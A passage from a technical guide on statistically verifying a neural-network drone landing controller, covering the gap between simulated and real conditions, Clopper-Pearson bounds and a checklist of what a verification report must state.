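*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, explains that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct. For the drone, one assumption is that the simulated landings resemble the real ones. More runs narrow the interval around the simulator's p, which may differ from the p the buyer cares about.

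The wind is a simple case. Suppose the drone lands safely with probability 0.999 in light wind and 0.96 in strong wind.

| Conditions | Share of landings in strong wind | p |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 10% | 0.9951 |
| Buyer's site | 30% | 0.9873 |

After a million simulated landings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9950 to 0.9952. This interval is very precise but supports the wrong decision for this site. A smaller test would have been less misleading because its wider interval might have included the site's true value.

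If the report gives separate results for light and strong wind, the buyer can weight them by how often each occurs at the site, as with the descent runs in the previous section. Reweighting can't account for gusts stronger than any in the simulation.

Errors in the physics are harder to correct, because recalculating the average cannot restore an effect that is missing from every run. For example, a simulator may leave out how air behaves under the rotors just above the ground, or assume that the battery always delivers full power.

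Real landings can expose a large error. If the real failure rate is 5%, 30 test flights have a 79% chance of producing at least one failure. But 30 flights without a failure only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5%. To establish a p of at least 0.99 from real flights alone, the engineers would again need 299 successes in a row, under conditions that match the buyer's site.

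If the supplier has only simulated results, the claim should name the simulator and the wind distribution in the same sentence as the probability.

### What a report must state

The following table lists what a reader needs in order to check the claim. The second column describes one possible test of the drone.

| What to state | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| The system | The exact network file, with its weights frozen and exploration switched off |
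| The property | The landing formula, with its limits on position, speed and tilt, and its 60-second deadline |
| Undecided and broken runs | Timeouts count as failures, and no run crashed the simulator |
| What varies between runs | Stated distributions of starting states, wind and sensor noise, all drawn afresh for each landing |
| Unresolved choices | None, because the wind has a distribution |
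| The simulator | Its version, its known omissions, and any comparison with real flights |
| The statistical method | One-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit, with the tool's version and settings |
| The stopping rule | 628 landings, fixed in advance |
| The raw counts | 627 successes and one failure |
| The result | p is at least 0.992, at 95% confidence |
| The threshold and any indifference region | Threshold 0.99, no indifference region |
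| Other claims | No other properties tested, so the whole error budget goes to this limit |
| Selection | The best of 50 checkpoints, chosen on earlier landings that are not in the count |
| Earlier attempts | None with this network |
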